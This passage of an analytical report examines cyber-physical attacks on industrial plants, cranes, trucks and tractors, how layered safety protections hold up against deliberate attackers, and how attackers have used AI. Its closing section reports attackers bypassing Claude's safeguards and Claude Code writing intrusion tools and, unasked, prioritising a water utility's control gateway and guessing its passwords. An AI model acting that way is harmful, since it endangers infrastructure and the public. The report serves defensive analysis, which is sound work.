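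The argument relies largely on two attacks aimed at Israel. In the first, an intruder altered a food company's refrigeration controls, destroying the compressors and releasing refrigerant into the air. Profero, which handled the response, attributed the attack to an Iranian state-directed group called Cyber Isnaad Front. The engineers could not get identical compressors, so they spent most of a week reworking much of the system. Kaspersky ICS CERT was surprised by how well the attackers understood refrigeration and its safety weaknesses. The attack caused damage as this report defines it, but neither account mentions an injury.

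The second case is ZionSiphon, malware aimed at water treatment and desalination plants. Its makers wanted to cause dangerous changes to the water, but the copy that the security company Darktrace analysed could not have done so. An error in the code that checked whether it was in Israel made it delete itself. Much of the code for communicating with controllers was also missing or incomplete.

The contrast is an imperfect test of the know-how argument. ZionSiphon failed first because of a programming mistake that an AI coding assistant might well have caught. Darktrace thought the malware was at an early stage of development, so its makers may have known more than the unfinished version shows. The food company's attackers needed to understand a type of refrigeration system that many businesses use. Thousands of technicians have that specialist knowledge, so it is much less exclusive than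 the knowledge behind Stuxnet or fast16, a sabotage program from 2005 that Kaspersky places almost in Stuxnet's class. Fast16 falsified the results of engineering simulations, and its makers evidently understood the physics being simulated.

The main reply to the know-how argument is that attackers can find much of this knowledge without spending years in an industry. Manufacturers publish manuals and specifications, which Green and colleagues note can include how long a component survives misuse. Groups like VOLTZITE are already stealing project files and diagrams, which contain many of the facts about a particular plant. An attacker can try to learn the rest by changing something and watching the response, the method Zhou and colleagues gave to AI agents in PLCBench.

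Each of these sources has limits. Manuals describe a product but not the plant around it, stolen files may be out of date, and experiments on a running process can expose the attacker or trip a shutdown. Some of what experienced staff know is not written down, as Slayton stressed in the case of Stuxnet. But an attacker can combine the sources, and doesn't need to understand the whole plant to break one part of it.

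Knowledge can also spread as software. Dark Reading's *Stuxnet's Earlier Version Much More Powerful And Dangerous, New Analysis Finds* quotes Langner's 2013 warning that experts could package their work into tools with simple menus. An expert would be needed only once, to find the weakness and design the attack, and the skill that later users need would then "drop dramatically". This works best for common equipment and badly for a target as unusual as Natanz.

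Kaspersky ICS CERT expects AI to soon close the gap in expertise between today's mass attackers and the experts of the past. It argues that industrial companies increasingly take OT problems to public AI models, and that attackers will exploit the knowledge these models accumulate as a result. Whether models accumulate knowledge this way is uncertain, because they don't learn from customers' questions unless the provider later trains on them. It seems more likely that attackers will benefit from the large amount of public engineering material that models have already been trained on, and from giving models stolen documents to explain.

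Know-how is probably the main barrier to precise damage at an unusual plant. The barrier is lower for common equipment because general engineering knowledge covers more of what an attacker needs, and AI is likely to lower it there first.

### How much time would faster coding save?

There is no good public measurement of how industrial attackers divide their time, so the figures here are illustrative. Let *f* be the share of the work that consists of coding, and suppose that AI makes the coding *s* times faster and changes nothing else. The other work still takes 1 − *f*, and the coding now takes *f*/*s*. The whole attack therefore speeds up by

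1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Computer designers call this formula Amdahl's law and use it to estimate how much faster a whole program runs when one part of it speeds up.

Suppose an attack would need 100 weeks of work, 20 of them coding. If AI makes coding ten times faster, those 20 weeks become two and the total falls to 82, so the attack is about 1.2 times as fast. If coding had been 60 of the 100 weeks, the total would fall to 46, and the attack would be about 2.2 times as fast. Even if AI could write all the code instantly, the attack would be only 1.25 times as fast in the first case and 2.5 times as fast in the second.

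The value of *f* surely varies between attacks. It was probably low for Stuxnet, since intelligence was the largest expense. It could be much higher for a group that already has access and good documents and wants a tool that works on many similar sites. It falls close to zero for the simplest attacks on exposed controllers.

If AI also helps with other steps, each share of the work gets its own speed-up:

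1 / (*f*₁/*s*₁ + *f*₂/*s*₂ + …)

where the shares add up to 1. The table applies this to the same imaginary attack.

| What AI speeds up | Weeks left of 100 | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Coding (20 weeks), ten times | 82 | 1.2 |
| Coding (60 weeks), ten times | 46 | 2.2 |
| Coding (20 weeks), ten times; studying documents (40 weeks), five times | 50 | 2.0 |
| Coding (20 weeks), ten times; everything else, two times | 42 | 2.4 |
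| Everything, ten times | 10 | 10 |

If an attack takes 100 weeks of work and coding is a fifth of that, doing everything else twice as fast saves 40 weeks, while coding ten times faster saves 18. An AI system that reads piping diagrams well could therefore help this attacker more than one that programs extremely well. Language models might also read and explain documents much faster than a person. They could help with access too, for example by writing to a supplier's engineers in the right technical language, as KAMACITE did at length in a phishing campaign in Europe. It is harder to see how a model would speed up buying a compressor to test on, or waiting for a plant to reach the right state.

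The formula also assumes the attacker could have finished without AI, only more slowly. A competent programmer who knows nothing about refrigeration might never have finished. If a model can supply the missing knowledge, it changes whether the attack is possible, and a figure like 1.2 badly understates the uplift. Faster coding doesn't help an attacker who lacks something a model can't supply, such as access to the right network or equipment for a test.

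The model's mistakes could reduce the gain. If it misreads a diagram, the attacker may target the wrong valve, and someone without process knowledge would struggle to catch the error. The attacker would therefore have to spend some of the time saved on design on extra testing. An attacker who doesn't mind failing could skip the testing and use the saved time to try more sites.

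## What stands between a compromised controller and an injury?

A worker near a compromised controller may be protected by an alarm, a separate safety system, a relief valve, a steel guard, or enough distance from the machine. Safety engineers design these protections for broken parts and human error, and they rate each one by how often it fails by chance. Those ratings hold against an attacker only for protections that no digital command can reach. Large chemical plants usually have some protections of this kind, but a small pumping station may have none.

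### From the alarm to the relief valve

Plants already withstand many bad commands. In *Consider the consequences*, Wyman (2017), a control engineer at Idaho National Laboratory, recalls an operator who doubted that an attacker could do more damage than he and his colleagues already had. Operators overfill tanks and spoil batches, but these mistakes rarely cause a disaster because other protections limit their effects. Wyman points out that an attacker may be able to disable some of those protections first.

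One safeguard is often the controller's own program, which may contain an interlock, such as an instruction that stops a pump if its inlet pressure drops too low. Anyone who can rewrite the program can delete the interlock, much as attackers disabled alarms and shutdowns in the United States in 2026. A pressure switch wired into the pump's circuit, like the float switch in the tank example, can't be removed by rewriting the program, but it may cost more to install and is harder to modify.

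If the program fails to control the process, an alarm should alert an operator. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, typically assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action one time in ten. With exceptional care over training and alarm design, the figure might improve to one in a hundred. But an attacker who silences the alarms and displays normal readings gives operators no reason to act. Separate analog alarms and dial gauges would help, but Wyman warns that they can be expensive and difficult to maintain.

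A safety instrumented system acts without waiting for an operator and should have its own sensors, controller and valves. But it is still a computer, and Wyman reports that plants often connect it to the ordinary control system, for instance through a shared network. A single attack could then disable the control program, the alarms and the safety system together. The attackers behind Triton reached the safety controllers at a refinery.

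Shutting down must also make the process safe. Cutting the power or closing a valve is often enough, but some processes need continued action, such as emergency cooling. HSE warns that protections of this kind depend heavily on electricity and other supplies, so they are only as independent as those supplies.

Mechanical safety devices work without a computer. In a typical relief valve, a spring holds the valve shut until the pressure in the vessel overcomes it. A rupture disk is a thin plate that bursts before the vessel does. Many steam turbines have a mechanical overspeed trip. If the shaft spins too fast, a spring-loaded weight on it moves outward and releases a latch, which cuts off the steam. Some newer turbines use electronic trips instead. These can be very reliable, but the owner has to check whether anyone can reach them over a network.

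Even if the equipment fails, nobody is hurt unless someone is close enough to be harmed. Shields can stop fragments from a broken rotor, and low walls called bunds can contain a spill. Some plants can remove the hazard altogether. Wyman notes, for example, that water utilities are replacing toxic chlorine gas with safer disinfectants.

Manual operation takes the compromised controller out of the process. It shortened the Ukrainian blackout of 2015, but it is too slow to stop a pressure vessel that is about to burst. It can also put people at greater risk, because someone may have to stand next to the machine and may make a mistake.

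### One accident in a million years

Engineers often use layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to decide whether a process has enough protection. They estimate how often something will go wrong, then multiply that frequency by the chance that each protection fails when needed.

Suppose a control fault would burst a pressure vessel if nothing intervened. These numbers are illustrative:

- The fault happens once in ten years.
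- The alarm, including the operator's response, fails 1 time in 10.
- The safety system fails 1 time in 100.
- The relief valve fails 1 time in 100.

The expected frequency of the accident is

0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001 per year

or one accident in a million years. The alarm reduces the frequency from once in ten years to once in 100, the safety system reduces it to once in 10,000, and the relief valve does the rest.

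*Calculating yourself into a corner using LOPA* (Beedle, 2020), by a process safety consultant, gives a similar example. The company in it accepts one death in a million years from a particular vessel bursting. To meet that target, according to the calculation, the safety system can fail no more than about 1 time in 120.

The multiplication is valid only if the protections fail independently. In Beedle's example, the alarm doesn't count as a protection when the fault is in the same control loop that triggers it. If the same were true of the vessel above, the result would be one accident in 100,000 years, even without an attacker.

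Beedle's main concern is that LOPA exaggerates risk. Analysts usually assume that a control loop fails dangerously once in ten years, but a site with 200 loops would then have about 20 dangerous failures a year, which he thinks is too many. Real faults are also more often gradual, so staff have time to correct them. He adds that two loops in the same control system are extremely unlikely to fail together if they use separate circuit cards.

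These are good arguments about chance failures but not about attacks, because an attacker can make a sudden change, and someone with enough access to the control system could change both loops, whichever cards the loops use.

The same problem affects spending. Beedle estimates that once a company has reduced the risk of a single death to one in 100,000 years, cost-benefit analysis would typically justify spending only about £4,000 more. A company might therefore decide against another relief device. That decision is sensible for chance faults, but the device might have been the only protection an attacker couldn't reach.

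### The same calculation against an attacker

The first number in the calculation, one fault every ten years, does not apply when an attacker causes the fault deliberately. The result is then a probability per attempt instead of a frequency per year.

A cyberattack may also change how likely a safeguard is to work. Wright, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Traditional Hazards Analysis Methods to Address Cyber Risks*, reviewed six hazard analysis methods for Idaho National Laboratory, including layer of protection analysis (LOPA). They recommend giving "no or low credit" to any safeguard that an attacker could reach by a digital path, even indirectly. How often a safety system breaks down in normal operation doesn't show whether it will work after someone has tampered with it.

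The next table applies this advice to the imaginary vessel. It assumes that the attacker already knows how to cause a dangerous rise in pressure, although working that out is often the hardest part.

| What the attacker controls or disables | Protection left | Chance of an accident per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Alarm and operator, safety system, relief valve | 1 in 100,000 |
| Controller and alarms | Safety system, relief valve | 1 in 10,000 |
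| Controller, alarms and safety system | Relief valve | 1 in 100 |
| Controller and alarms, where the vessel has no safety system or relief valve | None | Close to certain |

For the same vessel and valve, an attack that disables all the networked protections is as likely to cause an accident as 10,000 years of ordinary faults. This is because an attacker can deliberately disable the controller, the alarm and the safety system together, while ordinary faults would do so only by coincidence.

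The attacker also chooses when to attack, which affects whether anyone gets hurt. Beedle assumes that someone is near his vessel 10 percent of the time, but always during start-up. If the relief valve is the only protection left and an accident would injure anyone nearby, an attack at a random moment has a 1 in 1,000 chance of injuring someone, compared with 1 in 100 during start-up. Beedle notes that safety engineers often call assumptions like the 10 percent "lucky factors".

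Even the valve's 1 in 100 chance of failure could be too optimistic, because Beedle's figure applies to a valve in clean service that is the right size for the event. Wright and colleagues write that analysts often discard scenarios that need several independent failures because they are so unlikely. An attacker might cause such a combination on purpose, and the valve may be too small for it.

Repeated attempts on the same vessel would each add less than another 1 in 100 chance of an accident, because a valve that opened properly today will probably open tomorrow, and staff are likely to investigate why it opened. Attacks on many sites are a bigger concern. If an attacker got this far at 20 similar plants, and each valve's chance of failing was independent of the others, the chance of at least one accident would be 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent.

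Some researchers have proposed a "cybersecurity LOPA" (layer of protection analysis) that includes the probability of a successful attack. Wright and colleagues object that this would need reliable data on how likely cyber events are, and too few industrial attacks are publicly documented to provide it. They would ask instead whether an attack is feasible and how bad the result would be. Their approach is better for finding dangerous gaps, but it makes it harder for a company to decide when it has spent enough.

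### Keeping the safety system out of reach

If the attacker can't reach the safety system, the chance of an accident in the example remains 1 in 10,000 per attempt or lower, so separating safety from control could make the attack 100 times less likely to succeed. HSE advises plants to make protective systems sufficiently independent of the control system and to consider using different technology for different protections. Two safety controllers of the same model protect well against a broken part, but an attack that works on one will probably work on the other.

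Complete separation is inconvenient because operators want to see the safety system's status on their usual screens and managers want production data in the office. A one-way link can provide both. In a common design, the sending side has a light source and the receiving side has only a light detector. Data can leave the protected network, but no command can come back because malware cannot turn the detector into a transmitter.

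However, a one-way link protects only the connection it is installed on. Stuxnet probably reached Natanz on contractors' laptops and USB sticks, which a one-way link would not have stopped. Engineers also need some way to update the safety controller, and remote maintenance requires a two-way connection. If a plant adds one for convenience, an attacker can use it too.

Ordinary separation between networks gives less complete protection, but it still helps. The SANS Institute, commenting on Dragos's cases from 2025, concludes that similar intrusions were slower, easier to detect and easier to manage in well-separated networks. But most of the plants Dragos assessed had poor separation.

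### Consequence-driven engineering

Idaho National Laboratory's consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering assumes that a skilled and determined attacker will get into the network. *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering* (Oberhaus, 2025) describes the method's four steps. The owner first chooses the functions that must not fail, then traces the systems they depend on. Next, the team works out how an attacker could cause the worst outcome and what information the attacker would need. Finally, engineers remove or interrupt the digital paths that make that outcome possible.

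Physical protections fit this approach well. Wyman points out that every command that moves equipment, whether legitimate or malicious, must pass through a controller's output, and beyond that output there is only an electrical signal. A pump responds to that signal in the same way whether it comes from AI-written code, a human expert's code or an operator's mistake, so a physical safeguard that works against one works against all of them.

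Wyman applies this to an attack on a water pump. He asks whether a thermal cut-out would protect the motor, whether a surge tank or relief valve would protect the pipe, and where the water would go if the pipe broke. He goes on to ask whether portable pumps could maintain the supply. A plant can stop the harm at any of these points, but stopping it early is usually cheaper.

The method also helps owners decide what to protect first. Oberhaus describes a natural gas company that wanted to know how an attacker could cut the gas supply to power stations. The team examined thousands of miles of pipeline and found that a few compressor stations and digital devices needed better protection.

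There is little public evidence of how much the method reduces risk. Oberhaus was writing for the laboratory that developed it, and he reports a successful first trial at Florida Power and Light without giving measurements. The laboratory had completed more than 35 training and security engagements by July 2025 and licensed the method to 11 companies. Those are small numbers for a country with tens of thousands of water systems. The engagements were also with leading utilities and defence sites, which probably need the help less than small towns do.

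The case for the physical safeguards is stronger. Engineers already test relief valves and cut-outs, and they work the same way whether a fault or an attacker caused the problem. The main worry is that owners may change them later. Wright and colleagues found that most hazard analysis takes place during design or a major refit, with little guidance for the years of operation that follow. A maintenance team could replace a hard-wired switch with a networked one, and the original calculation would still count the switch as full protection.

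### How many plants would notice an intruder?

Network monitoring can't hold a valve open, but it may reveal an intruder who is still studying the plant. Published figures on how many plants have it vary widely:

| Source | Finding |
|---|---|
| Dragos' *OT Threat Landscape 2026* (2026) | Fewer than 10 percent of OT networks worldwide have meaningful monitoring |
| Dragos' *2026 OT Cybersecurity Year in Review* (2026) | 30 percent of OT networks have visibility |
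| Dragos, from its own assessments | 46 percent had adequate monitoring |
| SANS survey, summarised by Dragos (2025) | 49 percent have detection designed for OT |

These figures probably measure different things, and the two highest cover only companies that hired Dragos or answered a SANS survey. The gap between 10 and 30 percent is harder to explain, because both figures appear to describe OT networks in general. Dragos also sells monitoring, so it may benefit from low estimates. Still, every figure is below half, so most OT networks probably lack adequate monitoring.

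The SANS survey also found that coverage drops sharply at the lower Purdue levels, where the controllers are. A company may therefore see an intruder in its office network but lose track of them near the machinery.

Monitoring doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice an attack. In 56 percent of Dragos's penetration tests, in which hired testers play the attacker, the testers misused legitimate tools without triggering an alert. Software that looks for known malware would probably miss such misuse, and it could also miss new code, whether a person or an AI system wrote it. The success of monitoring for unusual behaviour, such as the decoy files at the larger Polish heat plant, depends less on who wrote the code.

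Slow detection is another limit. According to Dragos (2026), organisations with comprehensive visibility detected and contained ransomware in OT within five days on average, compared with 42 days across the industry. Some of that difference may be because better-run companies buy more monitoring. Five days could be quick enough to catch an attacker who needs weeks to learn how a process works, but it is too slow to stop a crude attack on an exposed controller, where the attacker may connect and change a setting on the same day.

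### Which plants have the least protection?

Safety instrumented systems are usually found only at hazardous sites such as refineries, nuclear power plants and dangerous chemical works, according to Wyman. Other plants rely on the control system itself or on non-digital protections to shut equipment down safely. The controller that an attacker would take over often runs the main logic that prevents equipment damage, and sometimes the only such logic.

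Plants without safety systems generally have less that can explode or poison people, and pressure vessels usually have relief devices, even at small sites. But equipment can still break, and whatever protections the Israeli food company had did not prevent damage to its compressors.

The most worrying sites are those where a moderate hazard depends on a single controller, such as one that runs the pump maintaining a town's water pressure or a refrigeration system near a workplace. Their owners are also less likely to have engineers who can redesign a process, or anyone watching the network at night. A full safety instrumented system may be more than such a site needs or can afford. A hard-wired level switch, a pressure cut-out or a timer that stops a motor from restarting too soon is much simpler, and can protect against the failure that would hurt someone.

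## Can cranes, trucks and tractors be attacked in the same way?

Cranes, trucks and tractors can be attacked in the same way up to a point. Researchers have moved full-sized cranes and slowed a moving truck by sending false commands, and in 2022 somebody reportedly locked stolen tractors from hundreds of miles away. Like PLCs, these machines carry out the commands they accept, but attackers reach them differently. The crane and truck tests needed someone close to the machine, while an attack on a whole fleet would probably require breaching the manufacturer's systems or getting its cooperation. None of the studies and reports discussed here describes a malicious attack of this kind that injured anyone.

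An attacker would need fewer steps to injure someone than at most fixed plants, because people work right beside cranes, trucks and tractors. A float switch can stop a tank from overflowing, but no equally simple switch stops a crane from swinging its load into someone. The attacker may also need to know less about the process, since anyone watching a crane can see where the load is and who is standing under it.

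### Radio remote controls

Many cranes, hoists and mining machines have an operator who walks alongside with a radio transmitter. Pressing a button sends a coded signal, and a receiver on the machine switches the matching motor on or off. If the receiver can't distinguish the operator's transmitter from someone else's, anyone who sends the right signal can move the machine without first breaking into an office network.

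In the main study of this route, *A Security Analysis of Radio Remote Controllers for Industrial Applications* (2019), Andersson, Balduzzi and colleagues at the security company Trend Micro tested 14 devices from seven manufacturers. They bought three for the laboratory, where they connected a toy crane to a real controller. The other 11 were in use at construction sites, factories and transport businesses. According to Dark Reading's *RF Hacking Research Exposes Danger to Construction Sites* (2019), two team members had permission to move a crane's arm at a European building site and moved it from side to side.

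Products from all seven manufacturers accepted a copy of a genuine command. The researchers could also switch each machine back on after its operator had pressed the emergency stop. For two manufacturers, they worked out how to construct commands that the operator had never sent. They didn't try this on the other five, so the study doesn't show how common this more serious weakness is.

Trend Micro (2019) traced the problems to three basic failings. The receivers did not check whether a command was new or a repeat, encryption was weak or missing, and the software for programming the controllers lacked protection. Car keys and garage-door openers usually have protection against repeated commands. The industrial controllers did have codes that matched a transmitter to its receiver, but these were meant to stop two operators from accidentally interfering with each other.

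These attacks mostly have to be made from nearby. Andersson and colleagues picked up signals from up to about 300 metres away, though stronger equipment would extend the range. But an attacker could hide a small transmitter during a short visit and operate it from elsewhere, or breach a computer that a supplier uses to program the controllers. Finding the right signal was among the harder parts, but the team managed it for one steel company using public information and many hours of listening nearby.

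Some manufacturers had issued fixes by 2019, but installing them can mean climbing to a receiver on top of the machine. The researchers saw one factory crane with a radio control that was installed in 2012 and that nobody had touched since. Many of the weak controllers are therefore probably still in use.

In 2019, the researchers wrote that their scenarios of sabotage, theft and extortion were "by no means based on actual occurrences". The lack of known cases is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of these controllers keep no record of the commands they receive, so investigators could easily mistake an attack for a malfunction. Lifting accidents also happen without any attacker. The researchers cite one at a nuclear power plant in 2013, when a temporary lifting machine failed and dropped part of a generator, killing one worker and injuring several others.

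### The network inside a truck

A modern truck contains several small computers that run the engine, brakes and dashboard and exchange messages over an internal network. Heavy vehicles in North America share a published standard for these messages, so that engines and other parts from different suppliers work together. An attacker can therefore look up much of what they would have to work out for a car, because car manufacturers mostly use their own secret formats.

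In *Truck Hacking* (2016), Burakova, Hass and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested what someone connected to this network could do to a 2006 semi-trailer tractor and a 2001 school bus. They made the truck accelerate while it was moving, stopped the driver from accelerating and disabled the engine brake, which slows a heavy vehicle without wearing out its ordinary brakes. They could also make the truck's gauges show whatever they chose. The gauge attack did not work on the bus, according to Fully Loaded's *Truck hacking experiment proves pathway exists say researchers*, so vehicles that share a standard are not all equally vulnerable.

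Press coverage made the results sound more alarming than they were. Park (2016), a trucking journalist, pointed out in *Can Big Trucks be Hacked?* that the researcher was sitting in the cab with a laptop plugged into the truck. The engine brake failed only below 30 miles per hour, and the driver had working ordinary brakes throughout. Park judged the attacks potentially risky but not life-threatening in every circumstance. That seems right, although sudden acceleration in heavy traffic could kill someone before the driver reacted.

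False gauge readings could make an attack more dangerous. The Michigan team thought an attacker could make a truck's gauge show normal air pressure while the real pressure fell. Low pressure can make the parking brakes come on at motorway speed. In Assante and Lee's terms, falsifying the gauge would be a manipulation of view. But the attacker would still need a way to lower the pressure, which the team did not demonstrate.

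The Michigan researchers expected that "a remote exploit will soon follow". Eight years later, Jepson, Chatterjee and Daily (2024) at Colorado State University showed a wireless version that worked from nearby. Their paper, *Commercial Vehicle Electronic Logging Device Security*, covers the devices that record how long a driver has been at the wheel, which US law requires in many trucks. These devices plug into the vehicle's internal network and often have a wireless connection. On an empty airfield, a passenger in a car replaced the software on the device in a 2014 truck while the truck drove alongside at about 20 miles per hour. Soon afterwards the truck slowed down. The researchers chose to slow the truck rather than try to speed it up because slowing it was safer.

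They also designed a worm, a program that copies itself from one device to the next. An attacker would need to get close to only one truck, and infected trucks would then spread it at rest stops and depots. The range between parked trucks was about 120 feet, but the team showed the worm spreading only between development boards that used the same kind of chip. They chose not to build a complete version for real logging devices, so nobody knows how far it would spread through a real fleet.

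Since the late 2010s, manufacturers have fitted many trucks with gateways that filter messages from plugged-in devices. These could limit such an attack, as could a driver who suspects the logging device and unplugs it. However, Jepson and colleagues note that researchers have found ways past some gateways. *Denial of Service Vulnerabilities in Commercial Vehicles* (Green, Chatterjee and Daily, 2025) examines flaws in the way trucks communicate with diagnostic equipment. About 880 logging devices are registered in the United States, but there are only a few tens of distinct models among them, so one flaw can affect many brands.

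### Machines without a driver

Some large mines haul ore in autonomous trucks with nobody in the cab. The Michigan driver could still brake, and a driver in Colorado could have pulled out the logging device, but a driverless truck has nobody aboard to do either. It depends on automatic braking and on a remote stop that the attacker may also be able to reach. But a mine can keep people out of the area where these trucks run, which makes a false command more likely to wreck a truck than to injure someone, except during maintenance or when a crew has to enter.

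The Michigan and Colorado teams both used ordinary trucks, so their results don't show how hard it would be to take control of a driverless one. Driverless mine trucks also depend on positioning signals and a site-wide radio network, which neither team tested.

According to the Michigan paper, as quoted in Fully Loaded, construction, farming, forestry and mining vehicles use the same network standard as trucks. Cranes are becoming more automated, and one manufacturer told Andersson and colleagues that customers had asked to replace the person operating the remote control with a computer. That would give an attacker on the computer network a route to the crane and remove the person most likely to notice a wrong movement.

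### Stolen tractors and the maker's remote services

Many manufacturers can connect remotely to machines they have sold, which lets them or their dealers locate a tractor, diagnose a fault or change some of its functions. An attacker who gained control of the remote-access system would not need to be near the machines.

In spring 2022, Russian troops occupying the Ukrainian city of Melitopol took all the equipment from a John Deere dealership. Fylyppov and Lister reported for CNN, in *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*, that the thieves shipped it to Chechnya, more than 700 miles away, and found that somebody had locked it remotely. DW's *How farm vehicles stolen by Russia were remotely disabled* (2022) reports that 27 machines were stolen.

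The story of the disabled tractors comes largely from one unnamed Ukrainian businessman. The Drive's *John Deere Tractors Stolen by Russia in Ukraine Remotely Disabled* (2022) notes that the reports do not say who locked the machines, so it could have been the manufacturer or the dealer. It adds that John Deere is known to have wireless control over various functions of its equipment, which makes the account plausible. Whoever locked the machines was using this control to protect the owner's property, so this was not an attack.

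The Melitopol case is good evidence that someone with the right access can make farm machines unusable from a distance, but not that anyone can steer a tractor remotely or stop one while it is working. A single tractor that won't start is a disruption, but locking thousands of them during a harvest could cause very large losses. Injury would probably require a service that can change how a machine moves, for instance through a software update, and a machine that accepts the change without approval from someone on site.

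### The dispute over Chinese-built port cranes

US officials worry that the Chinese manufacturer ZPMC could attack the port cranes it builds, or that the Chinese government could compel it to help. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly's port has a problem with the 'Buy America' law* (2026) reports that the state-owned company builds 70 percent of the world's ship-to-shore cranes, which lift containers off ships. Its share in US ports is about 80 percent, according to The Watch (2024), a US military magazine.

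A US Maritime Administration advisory, reproduced in Professional Mariner's *MarAd advisory*, warned that people may be able to control, service and program these cranes remotely, depending on how each is set up. U.S. Coast Guard Cyber Command's *2025 CTIME Chinese Cranes Special Edition* (2025) adds that workers in China often assemble and configure the parts, including those from other countries. Someone could tamper with a crane at that stage and later use that access to spy on a port, or to manipulate or disrupt the crane.

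The most concrete finding is from a congressional investigation, which reported cellular modems on some ZPMC cranes. ZPMC denied responsibility for installing them. The investigators wrote that ZPMC had probably done so but that this "remains unclear". Chinese officials denied any involvement and accused the United States of using national security as a pretext to harm Chinese business. The American Association of Port Authorities said the cranes had caused no known security breaches. Its members bought the cranes and would have to pay for new ones, so they have reasons to play down the danger, but The Watch's account does not describe a breach either.

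An attacker could get in through a modem, but a manufacturer could also install one simply to monitor its equipment. The US therefore has a strong case that the cranes could be accessed, but little evidence that anyone has used that opportunity. If China did use this access, it would more likely stop the cranes during a crisis than drop a container on a dockworker, because halting trade would serve a government better. An unexpected movement could still injure someone.

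Replacing the cranes would be slow. The Inquirer reports that no US company makes them, according to industry groups, and that only three manufacturers outside China sell them internationally. The US government has also suspended extra duties that would discourage new purchases of Chinese port cranes. The suspension lasts until 9 January 2027 while trade talks continue, according to Holland & Knight's *USTR Extends Section 301 Maritime Fee, Cargo Handling Equipment Duty Suspension* (2026). For now, the ports have to protect the cranes they already own, and gCaptain's *U.S. Coast Guard Sounds Alarm on Cyber Threats from Chinese Port Cranes* describes a Coast Guard directive that adds cybersecurity requirements for them. Controlling the remote connection is probably the most useful precaution, because it works whether the intruder is the maker or someone who has broken into the maker's network.

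### Which steps could AI make easier?

As with exposed controllers, AI-written code would help least with the easiest attacks. Copying a crane operator's command takes almost no programming, and Andersson and colleagues rated it easy in 2019. They rated constructing new commands as intermediate, and reprogramming a controller through a breached computer as hard. AI could plausibly speed up the intermediate and hard attacks, for instance by helping an attacker interpret recorded signals or understand unfamiliar software.

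AI could save only a limited amount of work in attacking trucks, because the attack already took little. The Michigan team needed less than two months, without AI or secret documents. Reverse-engineering the software on the Colorado logging device was more specialised, and AI help with that could matter more, since one result might apply to many similar devices.

| Route | Where AI could help | What the attacker would still need |
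|---|---|---|
| Radio remote control | Interpreting signals and constructing commands | Radio range, a hidden transmitter or a breached programming computer |
| Truck's internal network | Studying the standard and the software of attached devices | A physical connection, or wireless access to a device on the truck |
| Maker's remote service | Breaking into office systems and deceiving staff | Access to the service, and functions that can cause the intended harm |

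AI could add most to the possible scale of an attack through the manufacturer's remote service. Breaking into a manufacturer is mostly Stage 1 work in Assante and Lee's model, and AI can probably speed up that work. Once inside, the attacker could use the manufacturer's own tools and might need to write very little code for the machines. A large manufacturer is probably better defended than a building site, but one successful breach could reach thousands of machines.

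An attacker who wants to injure a particular person and is willing to go near a building site already has simpler ways to do it, and AI does not remove the risk of being seen there. The main reason to attack the crane instead would be that the injury might look like an accident. A log of radio commands would make the attack harder to disguise, and Andersson and colleagues found that some manufacturers already sell equipment that keeps one.

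## How have attackers used AI against industrial systems so far?

Attackers have so far used AI mainly to look things up, write scripts and find their way around office networks. At a Mexican water utility in January 2026, an AI model also identified a gateway to the industrial systems without being asked to, but the attempts to log in failed. In August, US agencies warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts to read and change data in Siemens controllers. None of the accounts discussed here reports a physical effect. They are better evidence for AI saving attackers time than for AI letting them do something new. In some of them, it isn't clear how investigators know that AI wrote the code.

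### ChatGPT and an Iran-linked group, 2024

The earliest case is mainly of historical interest because it involved much older models. OpenAI's short case study *CyberAv3ngers* (October 2024) describes ChatGPT accounts that the company had banned. The accounts appeared to belong to the group that had been breaking into Unitronics controllers since November 2023. OpenAI also links the group to a two-day disruption of water services in County Mayo, Ireland, in December 2023.

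The account holders asked which routers and PLCs were common in Jordan, what the default passwords of certain industrial devices were, and why some of their code returned an error. They also asked for a program that could exchange messages with controllers, and for advice on hiding malicious code and copying passwords after a break-in.

OpenAI concluded that its models had given the group only "limited, incremental capabilities" that it could have got from public tools without AI. OpenAI has an interest in saying that its product did little harm, but its conclusion is still easy to believe because the group often relied on weak or default passwords, and default passwords can be found in manuals. However, OpenAI's evidence came from the group's conversations with its models, and OpenAI didn't say whether the group ever used the answers against a real controller.

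### The Monterrey water utility, 2026

Investigators know much more about the Mexican case because they obtained the attackers' files. In late February 2026, researchers at the Israeli company Gambit Security recovered a large collection of material from a campaign against Mexican government organisations. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* dates the campaign from December 2025 to mid-February and counts nine victim agencies. Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* counts 11 government organisations, plus the water utility.

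The attackers used models from two companies. Paganini (2026) reports in *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies* that they bypassed the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude and sent more than 1,000 prompts to Claude Code, a version that can write and run software.

Gambit asked Dragos to analyse the part of the campaign that hit the utility, which provides water and drainage for the Monterrey area. Dragos published a summary of the results, *AI in the Breach*, in May. Its analysts examined more than 350 artefacts, mostly AI-generated malicious scripts. Claude planned the intrusion and wrote, tested and repaired the tools. OpenAI's GPT models processed the data the attackers collected and turned it into structured Spanish text.

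Claude's main tool was a 17,000-line Python program with 49 modules for jobs such as mapping the network, collecting passwords and getting into databases. All the modules built on published techniques. Claude revised the program when something failed. A separate program for controlling the computers the attackers had broken into went from a basic version to a professional one within two days. Dragos estimates that Claude did in hours what would traditionally have taken days or weeks.

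After getting into the utility's office network in January, the attackers used Claude to survey it. On one server, Claude found a platform that passes data between the industrial equipment and the office and lets staff monitor and control equipment through a web page. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*, the attackers had not specifically asked Claude to look for operational technology (OT). But Claude classed the platform as a high-value target because of its importance to critical infrastructure, and recommended it as a priority.

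A single password protected the page. Claude read the manufacturer's documentation and made lists of likely passwords, some factory defaults and others specific to the utility. Two rounds of automated login attempts followed, and all failed. The attackers then went back to stealing data elsewhere. Dragos found no evidence that they had accessed any control system or learned anything about how the plant was running.

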